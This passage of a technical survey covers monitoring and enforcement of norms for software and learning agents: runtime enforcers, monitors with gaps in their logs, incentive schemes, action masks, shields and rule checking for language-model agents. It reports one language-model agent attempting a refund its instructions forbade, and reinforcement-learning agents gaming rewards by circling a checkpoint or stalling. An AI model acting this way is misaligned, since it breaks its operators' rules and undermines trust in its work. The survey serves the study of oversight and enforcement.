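The seven-day rule is also difficult to enforce because an enforcer that only reacts to events cannot act if nothing happens on the seventh day. Hublet, Lima and colleagues address this in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* with an enforcer that can also act without an event to trigger it. They define a class of policies that such an enforcer can enforce, give an algorithm for enforcing them and prove the algorithm sound.

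*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents their next tool, EnfGuard, as a faster enforcer for a richer language. At each event, EnfGuard can return a command listing events to suppress and events to cause. As the clock advances, it can also issue commands that only cause events. Its policies can include totals and other aggregates, so it could block a withdrawal that would take a customer over a monthly limit.

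*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* evaluates EnfGuard on six new benchmarks that combine real and synthetic policies and logs. Hublet and colleagues consider poor performance and missing policy features the main obstacles to using earlier proactive enforcers. They conclude from the benchmarks that EnfGuard can enforce realistic policies without special adaptation and is fast enough for practical use. The results on guards and synthesis, by contrast, are worst-case theorems and include no running times. The tasks also differ, since an enforcer like EnfGuard works from a policy and a stream of events and does not search a model of all the agents.

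Developers still have to connect the enforcer to the software it controls. A policy refers to abstract events such as *pay*, while a program makes database calls and sends network messages. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers must ensure that the program reports its actions as the right events. They must also make the program carry out the enforcer's commands. For N1, the payment code has to wait for the enforcer's answer before sending money. If the enforcer causes a *receipt* event, the code has to file an actual document, which it can do only if the supplier has sent one.

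## When the monitor cannot see everything

The monitors and guards described so far had a complete record of events, but real logs have gaps. A network drops a message, a sensor fails, or a developer forgets to connect one of the programs managers use to revoke approvals to the log.

### How one missing event changes the verdict

The monitor for N1 stores one bit, "approval in force". The table shows this bit when the monitor sees everything, when it misses the revocation at step 3, and when it misses the approval at step 1. Bold type marks wrong values.

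| Step | Events | Complete log | Revocation missing | Approval missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | on | on | **off** |
| 2 | pay | on | on | **off**: false alarm |
| 3 | revoke | off | **on** | off |
| 4 | pay | off: violation | **on**: violation missed | off: violation |
| 5 | receipt | off | **on** | off |
| 6 | close | off | **on** | off |
| 7 | approve, pay | on | on | on |
| 8 | close | on | on | on |

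The error persists after the missed event because the update rule computes each new value from the old one. It lasts until the monitor sees another approval or revocation, which sets the bit regardless of its previous value.

Some errors are permanent. N3 forbids receipts from a supplier that the company has struck off, and a supplier is struck off only once. A monitor that misses this event will accept that supplier's receipts forever. A false alarm can also be permanent. If the monitor keeps a lasting record of violations with an "always so far" formula, the false alarm at step 2 makes that formula false for the rest of the history.

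If a log can omit events but contains no false ones, a designer can tell from the formula which kind of error to expect. A missing approval can only make $\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}$ false where it should be true, so it can cause false alarms but can't hide a violation. A missing revocation has the opposite effect, and a missing payment hides any violation the payment caused. For N2, a missing receipt causes a false alarm, while a missing payment or close hides a violation.

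### What a monitor cannot rule out

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, define a monitor by the runs it cannot tell apart. For each run $r$, the set $m(r)$ contains every run that might have occurred, as far as the monitor can tell. The monitor reports a violation if all runs in $m(r)$ break the norm and compliance if all of them obey it. Otherwise it gives neither verdict. Four properties follow:

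- A monitor is *correct* if $m(r)$ always contains $r$ itself.
- It is *sound* for a norm if it reports violations only on runs that break the norm.
- It is *complete* for a norm if it reports a violation on every run that breaks the norm.
- It is *sufficient* if it is both sound and complete.

Every correct monitor is sound, because if all runs in $m(r)$ break the norm, then so does $r$. The N1 monitor in the table is not correct when an event is missing from its log, because it treats the log as the full record and so rules out the run that happened.

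Combining two monitors means intersecting the sets of runs that each leaves possible. A monitor that checks a single yes-or-no property of the run is sufficient on its own only if that property is equivalent to the norm or its negation, except in the trivial cases where every run or no run breaks the norm. But $k$ such monitors can together sort runs into as many as $2^k$ groups, so several monitors that check simple properties may replace one that checks a complicated property.

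In Bulling and colleagues' main example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. If both are waiting, the left-hand car must let the other go first, and they must never be on the stretch together. Three monitors each ask about the right-hand car at the moment the left-hand car enters:

1. Is it waiting, and does it keep waiting?
2. Is it on the stretch, and does it stay there?
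3. Is it entering at the same moment?

The three monitors together are enough to determine whether a run is compliant, although none of them is enough alone. A single "yes" among the three answers means a violation, and three "no" answers mean that the left-hand car entered lawfully. If the left-hand car never enters, all three answers are trivially "yes", so this also indicates a compliant run.

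Combining monitors cannot recover information that none of them recorded. Separate logs of approvals, revocations and payments are enough to check N1 if they share the same step numbers. If their clocks disagree, it may be impossible to tell whether a revocation came before or after a payment.

Checking whether a combination of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, and so is finding a sufficient subset of those available. The definitions apply to infinite runs, so even a sufficient monitor may never reach a point where it can report a breach. Bulling and colleagues leave finite runs to future work.

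### Logs with known and unknown gaps

The same idea works for finite logs with missing events. The method and the table in this subsection are original working.

Suppose records are numbered and record 3 is missing. The manager may have revoked the approval at that step or done nothing, so the stored bit could now be on or off, and the monitor tracks both possibilities. When the agent pays at step 4, N1 is true in one case and false in the other, so the monitor marks the payment as unresolved and someone can ask the manager. The approval at step 7 switches the bit on in both cases, which ends the uncertainty about its value.

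A formula with $k$ stored bits may require the monitor to track up to $2^k$ combinations of bit values. A method that needs less computation assigns each bit "true", "false" or "unknown" and combines them by simple rules, so that "true or unknown" is true. Its "true" and "false" verdicts are always correct, but it can return "unknown" unnecessarily. For example, when the value of $\mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}$ is unknown, it returns "unknown" for $\mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve} \vee \neg\mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}$, which is always true.

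Gaps in the log are much worse when the monitor cannot detect them. If any event might be missing, a monitor that allows for every possibility can never report a violation of N1, because the missing events might include an approval. Such a monitor is correct in Bulling and colleagues' sense but useless, so a designer may prefer one that treats the log as complete, provided the designer knows which events can go missing.

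| Gap in the log for N1 | Is every reported violation real? | Does the monitor report every violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments or revocations missing | Yes | No |
| Approvals missing | No | Yes |
| All three kinds missing | No | No |
| Events in the wrong order | No | No |
| Whole steps missing, gaps marked, both possibilities kept | Yes | No, but it marks doubtful steps as unresolved |
| Only empty steps missing | Yes | Yes |

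The last row depends on the formula. Empty steps don't affect N1, but they do affect the stricter rule $\textit{pay} \rightarrow \mathsf{Y}\,\textit{approve}$. If an empty step between an approval and a payment is missing from the log, the payment wrongly appears to comply.

### Weakening a norm until the monitor can check it

If better equipment is too expensive, the organisation can change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to do this for norms with a trigger and a deadline, such as N2. (Its violation formulas include the "yesterday" operator missing from the 2013 version.) The monitor in the paper can run a fixed list of yes-or-no tests on each state, and it cannot distinguish two histories that give the same results at every step.

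The replacement norm may use only questions the monitor can answer. Anyone who breaks it must also have broken the original norm, so that nobody is punished unfairly. The best replacement catches every violation that any other permitted replacement would catch.

The method finds it by approximating each part of the norm separately. An *inner approximation* of a condition is the broadest observable condition that implies it. An *outer approximation* is the narrowest observable condition that the original condition implies. For an obligation, the method uses inner approximations of the trigger and the deadline, and an outer approximation of the required act. The following example applies the method to N2 for a monitor with three blind spots.

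| Part of N2 | What the monitor can see | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a payment | Bank payments, but not cash | A bank payment |
| Required act: filing a receipt | That the agent uploaded a file, but not its contents | Uploading any file |
| Deadline: the books close | Month-end closings, but no others | The month-end close |

The new norm is "after a bank payment, upload a file before the month-end close". An agent that breaks it has made a payment and filed no receipt by the time the books closed, so it has also broken N2. But the new norm does not detect violations of N2 that involve cash payments, uploads that aren't receipts, or receipts filed after a mid-month closing.

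An approximate prohibition uses inner approximations of the trigger and the forbidden act, and an outer approximation of the deadline. In Alechina and colleagues' example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and a camera can detect only speeds above 70. The best enforceable norm therefore forbids driving at 80, so drivers can travel at 70 without penalty.

Sometimes the replacement norm is useless. Suppose a designer writes part of N1 as "after a revocation, do not pay until a new approval", and the monitor has no evidence of revocations. No observable condition guarantees that a revocation has occurred, so the replacement norm never takes effect.

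Swapping the inner and outer approximations gives a stricter norm, under which the monitor detects every violation but also flags some compliant agents. This would suit a guard that blocks payments, if a delayed payment does much less harm than an unauthorised one. Neither version helps when the organisation cannot change the rule, as with a tax law.

Computing the best replacement is easy for a norm with three questions, like the one above, but it can take exponential time in general, and a much faster general method is unlikely. Alechina and colleagues prove this by a reduction from *interpolation*. The interpolation problem is to find, for a valid implication $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$, a formula $\chi$ that uses only the atoms $\varphi$ and $\psi$ share, such that $\varphi \rightarrow \chi$ and $\chi \rightarrow \psi$ are both valid. If the monitor can observe exactly the shared atoms,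 the outer approximation of $\varphi$ is such a formula. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some interpolants are exponentially long, so even writing down the answer would take exponential time.

### Monitors that share the work

In a large system, one central monitor may be unable to observe everything or may take too many resources to run. Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, in *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, instead consider a network of monitors that exchange observations. Bauer reports experiments in which local monitors checked LTL formulas with negligible delay, generally using fewer messages than it would take to send every observation to a central point. According to Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, monitors that may crash can check some properties consistently only if each has a large enough set of verdicts to choose from.

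These monitors are programs with no interests of their own. If the agents do the monitoring themselves, this work may conflict with their other goals, a problem Dastani and colleagues call strategic monitoring. Checking takes effort, so each agent would rather leave it to the others.

### Paying agents to check one another

In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), Alechina, Halpern and colleagues solve this problem with tokens. In their example, agents post content on a website that bans copyrighted images and abuse. An agent pays one token to submit a post, and another agent earns tokens by checking posts. If the checker finds a violation, the system discards the post before it appears. Fines would not work, because an offender could leave and rejoin under another name.

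The checker earns tokens only for finding a bad post. If a fraction $b$ of posts are bad, the reward is $1/b$ tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post. With 5% bad posts, each bad post found earns 20 tokens.

The number of tokens has to stay constant, because nobody needs to check if there are too many, and agents cannot afford to post if there are too few. The system therefore keeps no tokens itself. The poster's token goes to a randomly chosen agent that does not already have too many, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the checker's reward. Although a single agent pays each reward, everyone pays the same on average if violations are accidental.

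Each agent volunteers to check whenever it has fewer than $k$ tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are sufficiently patient, some value of $k$ makes this strategy an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. In that equilibrium, checkers catch every accidental violation.

When violations are deliberate, however, Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. In their model, a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth $\kappa > 1$. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, so authors would again gain more from bad posts than from good ones.

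They can make bad posts as rare as they like, but they cannot eliminate them. The system has each post checked with probability $1 - 1/\kappa$. If $\kappa = 2$, half of the bad posts get through, so a bad post is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. Authors then have no reason to prefer either, and in equilibrium they submit bad posts at a chosen low rate $\beta^*$.

If the observed rate $\beta$ differs clearly from the target, the probability of a check changes to $1 - \beta^*/(\beta\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 2$ and twice the target rate, 75% of posts are checked, which makes bad posts unprofitable. At half the target rate, none are checked, so bad posts become profitable again. The scheme depends on a steady supply of violations because they are the checkers' only source of income.

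*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) extends the scheme to agents that join and leave, and shows that coalitions up to a certain size cannot gain by colluding. The theorems concern very large systems, but in simulations 1,000 agents were enough for the distribution of tokens to settle quickly and stay stable.

### When nobody can prove a violation

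The token scheme assumes that a checker who finds a violation can prove it. But whether something is a violation is often a matter of judgement, as when editors disagree about whether a Wikipedia article is balanced. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, therefore use a committee whose members vote. A member that disagrees with the majority pays a token, and one that joins a majority in rejecting a contribution earns a reward. They set the reward so that honest members gain on average and members that vote without examining the contribution lose.

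Honest voting is an equilibrium under these rules, but so is every member always voting "acceptable". Alechina and colleagues expect the honest equilibrium in practice because most members want the standards upheld.

In one example, a committee has ten members who each err 10% of the time, and the target error rate is 0.05%. A majority would wrongly accept a bad contribution only about 0.015% of the time. But ties count as rejections, so the committee would wrongly reject a good one about 0.16% of the time, which is above the target. Using ten members is also worthwhile only if each check costs less than a tenth of what a contribution is worth to its author.

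These figures assume that members err independently. If a committee checked payments against N1 using the log that omits the revocation, all ten members could examine the log carefully and still approve the payment at step 4. A member that had heard about the revocation elsewhere and voted against the payment would lose a token.

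## Agents that learn by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error instead of following a hand-written program. At each step it sees the current state, chooses an action, and then receives a number called the reward. It looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent therefore gains nothing by remembering the past, and the usual learning algorithms rely on this.

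A norm about the past breaks that assumption, because the current state alone does not show whether an approval is in force. In the example history, *close* is the only event at both step 6 and step 8, but the agent may pay at the next step only after step 8. Trial and error is also a problem, because an agent that has to learn from experience that unauthorised payments are bad will make many of them first.

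### One formula for each action

Pure-Past Action Masking, which Varricchione and colleagues published in 2024, deals with both problems. The designer writes a past-time formula $\varphi_a$ for each action $a$. Before every step, a program called a mask evaluates these formulas on the history so far and removes the actions whose formulas are false. The agent chooses among the rest. For N1, the mask needs

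$$\varphi_{\textit{pay}} = \neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}$$

and leaves all other actions free. The mask applies from the first step of training, so the agent never tries a payment that the formula rules out.

Like the synthesised norms described earlier, the mask rules out actions before the agent acts, so it cannot stop a payment that coincides with a revocation. It would also block the payment at step 7, whose approval arrives in the same step.

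The mask can use information that the agent does not have, such as a log of approvals, but the agent cannot plan around information it lacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore add the mask's stored truth values to the state. The agent then learns over pairs $(s, v)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $v$ is the set of subformulas that are currently true. In the purchasing example, $v$ shows whether an approval is in force, which distinguishes step 6 from step 8.

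They prove that no policy that obeys the mask, even one that consults the whole history, does better than the best policy over these pairs. Suppose two histories end in the same state with the same truth values. The mask allows the same actions after both, and each action has the same chances of leading to any state and reward. By the update rule, the next truth values depend only on the current ones and the new events. The agent can therefore achieve the same results after either history, so remembering more of the history would not help.

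The theorem assumes that the events the mask reads follow the Markov pattern too. The chance of a revocation may depend on the current state, the current events and the agent's action, but not on anything hidden. The theorem shows only that the best compliant policy is still available. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that a masked agent "will always learn an optimal policy", but that also requires a learning algorithm guaranteed to find one.

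The extra truth values enlarge the learning problem, because each one can double the number of states. This growth matters more to an agent that keeps a table with an entry for every state than to one that takes a list of features as input, since each truth value adds only one entry to the list.

### Masks and shields

Masks are an alternative to shields, which Alshiekh and others introduced for reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer of a shield states what the whole system must never do, in LTL with "always" and "next", and a program works out which actions to block. It translates the formula into an automaton and combines this with a simplified model of the environment. It then treats the result as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the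 agent among those states. (Some shields instead let the agent choose first and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.)

Building a shield takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A mask needs neither this computation nor a model of the environment, but the designer has to know the right condition for each action. The condition is obvious for N1. For the rule about struck-off suppliers, the designer would have to notice that paying such a supplier leads to trouble later, which the program that builds a shield would find automatically.

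Varricchione and colleagues also prove that for every shield there is a mask that blocks exactly the same actions. An automaton built from an LTL formula cannot count modulo a number, so a past-time formula can describe the histories that lead to each of its states. The mask then allows an action if the history has led to a state in which the shield would allow it. This result concerns only expressive power. Writing the mask's formulas this way requires building the shield first, and the mask has to read the current state of the shield's environment model.

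### Lookahead done by the designer

An example that Varricchione and colleagues take from the work on shields shows how much the designer of a mask has to work out. An agent controls the intake valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, and the level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If *on* and *off* stand for the valve's setting, the mask is:

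$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi_{\text{open}} &= (\textit{level} \le 93) \wedge \big(\textit{off} \rightarrow (\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{off} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{off})\big) \\
\varphi_{\text{close}} &= (\textit{level} \ge 4) \wedge \big(\textit{on} \rightarrow (\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{on} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{on})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The numbers 93 and 4, which are not in the safety requirement, come from working out the worst case over the three seconds in which the agent cannot change its decision.

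| Choice | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at 93 litres | 95 | 97 | 99: safe |
| Open at 94 litres | 96 | 98 | **100: too full** |
| Close at 4 litres | 3 | 2 | 1: safe |
| Close at 3 litres | 2 | 1 | **0: empty** |

A guard with a lookahead of three would do this calculation while the system runs. Here the designer has done it in advance and written down the answer, which is correct only as long as the flow rates used are correct. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the first threshold would have to be 90.

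Varricchione and colleagues assume that after every possible history, the mask allows at least one action. The formulas above do not meet that assumption if the agent has to choose "open" or "close" every second. (This check and the correction are original working.) Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. It may not choose "open" again, because 95 is above 93, and it may not choose "close", because the valve has been open for only one second. The same thing happens after it closes the valve at 4 litres. The mask needs separate thresholds for changing a setting and for keeping it:

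$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi_{\text{open}} &= (\textit{on} \wedge \textit{level} \le 97) \vee (\textit{off} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\,\textit{off} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{off} \wedge \textit{level} \le 93) \\
\varphi_{\text{close}} &= (\textit{off} \wedge \textit{level} \ge 2) \vee (\textit{on} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\,\textit{on} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{on} \wedge \textit{level} \ge 4)
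\end{aligned}$$

If the tank starts half full, these formulas always leave the agent an action.

### A party and a boat race

Varricchione and colleagues tested masks in two small simulated worlds, each a grid of five squares by five. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests at a party and earns a reward for each completed delivery. It must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or a second snack. The robot cannot tell children from adults, and it does not remember whom it has served. The mask can do both, and it restricts the "serve" action with this formula:

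$$\bigvee_{g} \textit{at}_g \wedge \Big( (\textit{food} \wedge \neg\mathsf{P}\,\textit{fed}_g) \vee \big(\textit{drink} \wedge \neg\mathsf{P}\,\textit{served}_g \wedge (\neg\textit{minor}_g \vee \neg\textit{alcohol})\big) \Big)$$

The atoms *food*, *drink* and *alcohol* describe what the robot is holding, and the others indicate which guest it is next to, who has had food or a drink, and who is a child.

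The comparison agent had a *restraining bolt*, which De Giacomo and three co-authors proposed in 2019. This device gives the agent extra reward when the history satisfies a formula, to encourage it to learn to comply, but doesn't block any actions. Both agents used Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, and each had ten runs of 4,000 iterations, with at most 1,000 steps per iteration.

The agent with the restraining bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. If this figure is for a whole run, that is about one violation for every 24 iterations. The masked agent could not break them. It also earned more and learned to complete all four deliveries sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to try. The violation count doesn't show how the agent with the bolt would behave after training. Both agents chose a random action a fifth of the time to explore, and Varricchione and colleagues do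 not separate violations due to exploration from those the agent had learned to commit.

In the second world, a boat should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching a checkpoint from the correct direction earns 3. An agent can exploit this by stepping back and forth over one checkpoint, which earns a net point every two steps without getting anywhere. The mask prevents it by allowing each move only after certain checkpoints. The boat may go west, for example, only if the last checkpoint it passed was the southern or the eastern one:

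$$\varphi_{\text{west}} = \neg(\textit{north} \vee \textit{west}) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} (\textit{south} \vee \textit{east})$$

Varricchione and colleagues measured performance as clockwise moves minus anticlockwise moves, with a maximum of 100. Over ten runs of 200,000 steps, an ordinary Q-learning agent ended with a median of 0, having learned to go back and forth. The masked agent learned the optimal policy and sailed complete laps. The mask clearly succeeded, but its formulas more or less specify the boat's direction. The mask also forbids the boat from moving at the start, because all four "since" formulas are false until the boat has passed a checkpoint. The designer therefore has to count the starting position as a checkpoint or add an exception.

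### Learning the constraints from demonstrations

A designer who cannot state the rules may still be able to show the agent how others behave. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe an agent that watches experts shop in a simulated supermarket. If the experts always take the same action in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of them as permitted. It treats all other actions in that state as forbidden, and then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted ones. Scheutz and Little report that the agent learned quickly and broke no norms in the shopping task.

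The method assumes that every demonstrator obeys the norms and that each action always has the same result. Scheutz and Little also acknowledge that an action the agent infers is obligatory may just be the most efficient one. The bigger problem for N1 is that these constraints depend only on the current state. An agent that had watched colleagues pay just after the books closed would conclude that payment is permitted whenever the books have just closed, with or without an approval. The agent could take the approval into account only if someone first added it to the state.

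### Punishing violations

A mask can only remove actions. To make an agent file a receipt before the books close, the mask would have to remove every other action at the right moment, and the designer may not know when that is. Restraining bolts can express such duties more easily because they change the agent's rewards instead of restricting its actions.

However, rewarding compliance can lead an agent to delay its work. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes this problem, which Neufeld and two other co-authors had found in 2024. A formula for compliance is also true when the norm does not apply, so an agent can collect rewards by making a run last as long as possible. For example, N1 is true at every step without a payment, so an agent rewarded for each such step would benefit from putting off its work indefinitely.

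Neufeld and her co-authors therefore turned the method around. A *normative restraining bolt* uses violation formulas and subtracts points whenever one becomes true. The formulas use future operators and apply to finite histories. The one for N2 would be

$$\mathsf{F}\big(\textit{pay} \wedge (\neg\textit{receipt} \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \textit{close})\big)$$

which becomes true when the books close without a receipt. (Under this formula, a receipt filed in the same step as the close is too late.) An automaton tracks the formula, and its current state becomes part of what the agent sees, much like the truth values from a mask. After a violation the automaton goes back to its starting state, so that one missed receipt costs the agent once and the next one costs it again. For a duty to keep something true, such as keeping the audit log on, it goes back only one state, and the agent loses points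 at every further step of the breach.

If the reward for breaking a norm is larger than the punishment, the agent's best policy is to break it. An earlier method calculates punishments that enforce a strict ranking of norms, but it needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment. Neufeld and colleagues also argue that a strict ranking is often undesirable, since a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions above everything else will stay parked.

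They searched for punishments instead. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of punishments, each punishment between 50 and 5,000 points, and trained five policies for each combination. Their measure combines the game score with compliance. Each level of priority counts ten times as much as the one below, so a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

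### Conflicting norms in Pac-Man

The test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues imposed these norms in various combinations:

- *vegan*: do not eat ghosts.
- *hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
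- *penalty*: after eating a ghost, stand still for one turn. (This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.)

When *hungry* and *vegan* conflict, *hungry* takes priority, so the ideal is to eat exactly one ghost. The agents learned with two widely used neural-network methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The table gives averages per game over 20 trained policies, each playing 10,000 games.

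| Norms in training | Method | Breaches of *hungry* | Ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| *vegan* | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| *hungry* | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| *hungry*, *vegan* | PPO | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| *hungry*, *vegan* | DQN | 0.406 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| *hungry*, *vegan*, *penalty* | PPO | 0.033 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

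PPO came close to the ideal. With both conflicting norms, it broke *hungry* in fewer than 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game. With *penalty* added, it failed to stand still only about three times in a thousand games, compared with more than three times per game without norms. Neufeld and colleagues know of no earlier deep-learning method with explicit norms that can handle norms that set a deadline, as *hungry* does, or depend on another breach, as *penalty* does.

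The DQN agents often avoided breaking *hungry* in a different way, by never reaching its deadline, a score of 100. They broke *hungry* in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining games, about half, they did neither, which is possible only if the score stayed below 100. Their average score of 44 is consistent with this.

The method also worked less well when the agents learned from images of the game. They learned to obey *vegan*, but when *hungry* was the only norm, they broke it in about 14% of games. When norms conflicted, training produced no policies that played well. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay between failing to eat a ghost and the punishment at 100 points, which makes it hard for the agent to connect the two.

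Another approach gives the agent a normative supervisor, a program that checks each action against the norms and corrects it if necessary. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, like the one described earlier, can do the checking. Neufeld and colleagues cite averages of 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game for a supervisor in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. Two recent methods that plan with an abstract model of the game averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations of *vegan* in the smaller maze.

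All these figures are averages from experiments, so they don't guarantee how an agent will behave in its next game. A mask does give a guarantee, but only about actions, and "eat a ghost" is not an action in Pac-Man. The ghosts wander at random, and a frightened one can run into Pac-Man. To guarantee *vegan*, a designer would need movement rules that keep Pac-Man out of reach of frightened ghosts, but in a narrow maze Pac-Man may not always have a move that does this.

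Both methods also need correct information about events. Neufeld and colleagues assume a program that reports which atoms are true in each state. If the program makes mistakes, their agent receives undeserved punishments or escapes deserved ones, and learns the wrong behavior. Similarly, a mask that misses a revocation allows the payment.

### Several learning agents

In a multi-agent system, the safety of an action can depend on what the other agents do in the same step. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) presents a central shield that checks the joint action of all the agents. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the paper also presents a version that divides the work among several smaller shields, each responsible for some of the agents. Both versions prevented collisions during training and had little effect on how well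 the agents learned, but the researchers had to divide the work by hand.

A central shield also needs to communicate with every agent. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis developed an algorithm that splits a central shield into individual shields that work without communication. Luchi did the same for masks in a master's thesis supervised by Alechina, *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Past-time formulas define the safe joint actions, and an algorithm turns them into a separate mask for each agent. Luchi proves that the separate masks keep the safety guarantee of the central mask.

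Splitting a joint mask into one mask per agent can rule out safe joint actions. Suppose two purchasing agents share one approval that covers a single payment. It is safe for either agent to pay alone, or for neither to pay. If each agent's mask allows only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither agent is ever allowed to pay.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this example to motivate contracts between agents. If the second agent promises not to pay, the first may do so. Each contract is a list of such promises, one per agent, written as LTL safety formulas that together imply the overall requirement. Each agent may rely on the others' promises, so a program checks the whole contract at once to make sure this circular reasoning is sound. It computes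 the largest set of states in which every agent can have at least one allowed action and no combination of allowed actions leads out of the set, so a system that starts in the set stays there.

The program certifies a library of contracts in advance. During training, another program tries them out and favours those under which the team earns the most reward, switching contracts only between episodes. Adalat and colleagues prove that every episode is safe. They also prove that the library preserves the best safe policy if at least one of its contracts allows that policy, but they do not prove that training will find it.

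They tested the method in six simulated environments. In one, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always be able to get back. Without promises, the runner's mask has to allow for another agent stepping off a plate, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. If the other two promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, it can go through. In three of the six environments, the safety requirement could not be split into ordinary individual shields. In the other three, agents earned more reward with contracts than with such shields, and their results approached those of a central shield.

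The history can also settle who goes first. The following pair of masks is original working, for agents that can both see every payment:

$$\varphi_{\textit{pay}_1} = \neg\textit{pay}_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{pay}_2 \qquad\qquad \varphi_{\textit{pay}_2} = \neg\varphi_{\textit{pay}_1}$$

The first agent may pay only if the second was the last to pay, and the second may pay only when the first may not. So they can never both pay in the same step, but an agent with nothing to buy can block the other indefinitely.

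These guarantees hold only if every agent uses its mask, just as Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws worked only if every programmer obeyed them. If the second purchasing agent belongs to another company and runs without a mask, the first agent's mask can no longer prevent a double payment.

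## Agents built on language models

A language model turns input text into output text. To let it act, developers put it in a loop with tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or pay an invoice. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. A surrounding program, often called a harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The loop continues until the model gives its final answer. Each run therefore leaves a history of calls and results, and a monitor can check past-time formulas against it.

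Developers usually put the rules in the model's instructions, but models do not always follow them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a payment method that the customer had not used for the purchase, although its instructions forbade this.

A typical rule for such agents is to take no irreversible action on an object unless a user has already approved it for that object. For deleting files, the formula is:

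$$\textit{delete}(x) \rightarrow \mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}(x)$$

Suppose the user approves the deletion of file 17 and the agent deletes file 18. The formula $\textit{delete} \rightarrow \mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}$ is true because an approval came earlier, but $\textit{delete}(x) \rightarrow \mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}(x)$ is false for $x = 18$. To check the formula with the variable, the monitor must store the set of approved files, as the monitor for N2 stored the invoices awaiting a receipt. If users can withdraw an approval, the right-hand side becomes $\neg\textit{revoke}(x) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}(x)$, as in N1.

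### Checking each call before it runs

Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C to enforce rules of this kind. Its specification language has operators such as "before" and "after", variables, and queries about the current state of a database. One rule makes a shop's agent identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. In past-time notation, it is roughly:

$$\textit{open}(o) \rightarrow \exists u\,\big(\textit{owner}(o,u) \wedge \mathsf{P}\,\textit{identified}(u)\big)$$

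While the model is writing a tool call, Agent-C checks whether adding the call to the history would break any rule. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. With open-weight models it can go back to a single word or argument, but with closed models it has to request a whole new call.

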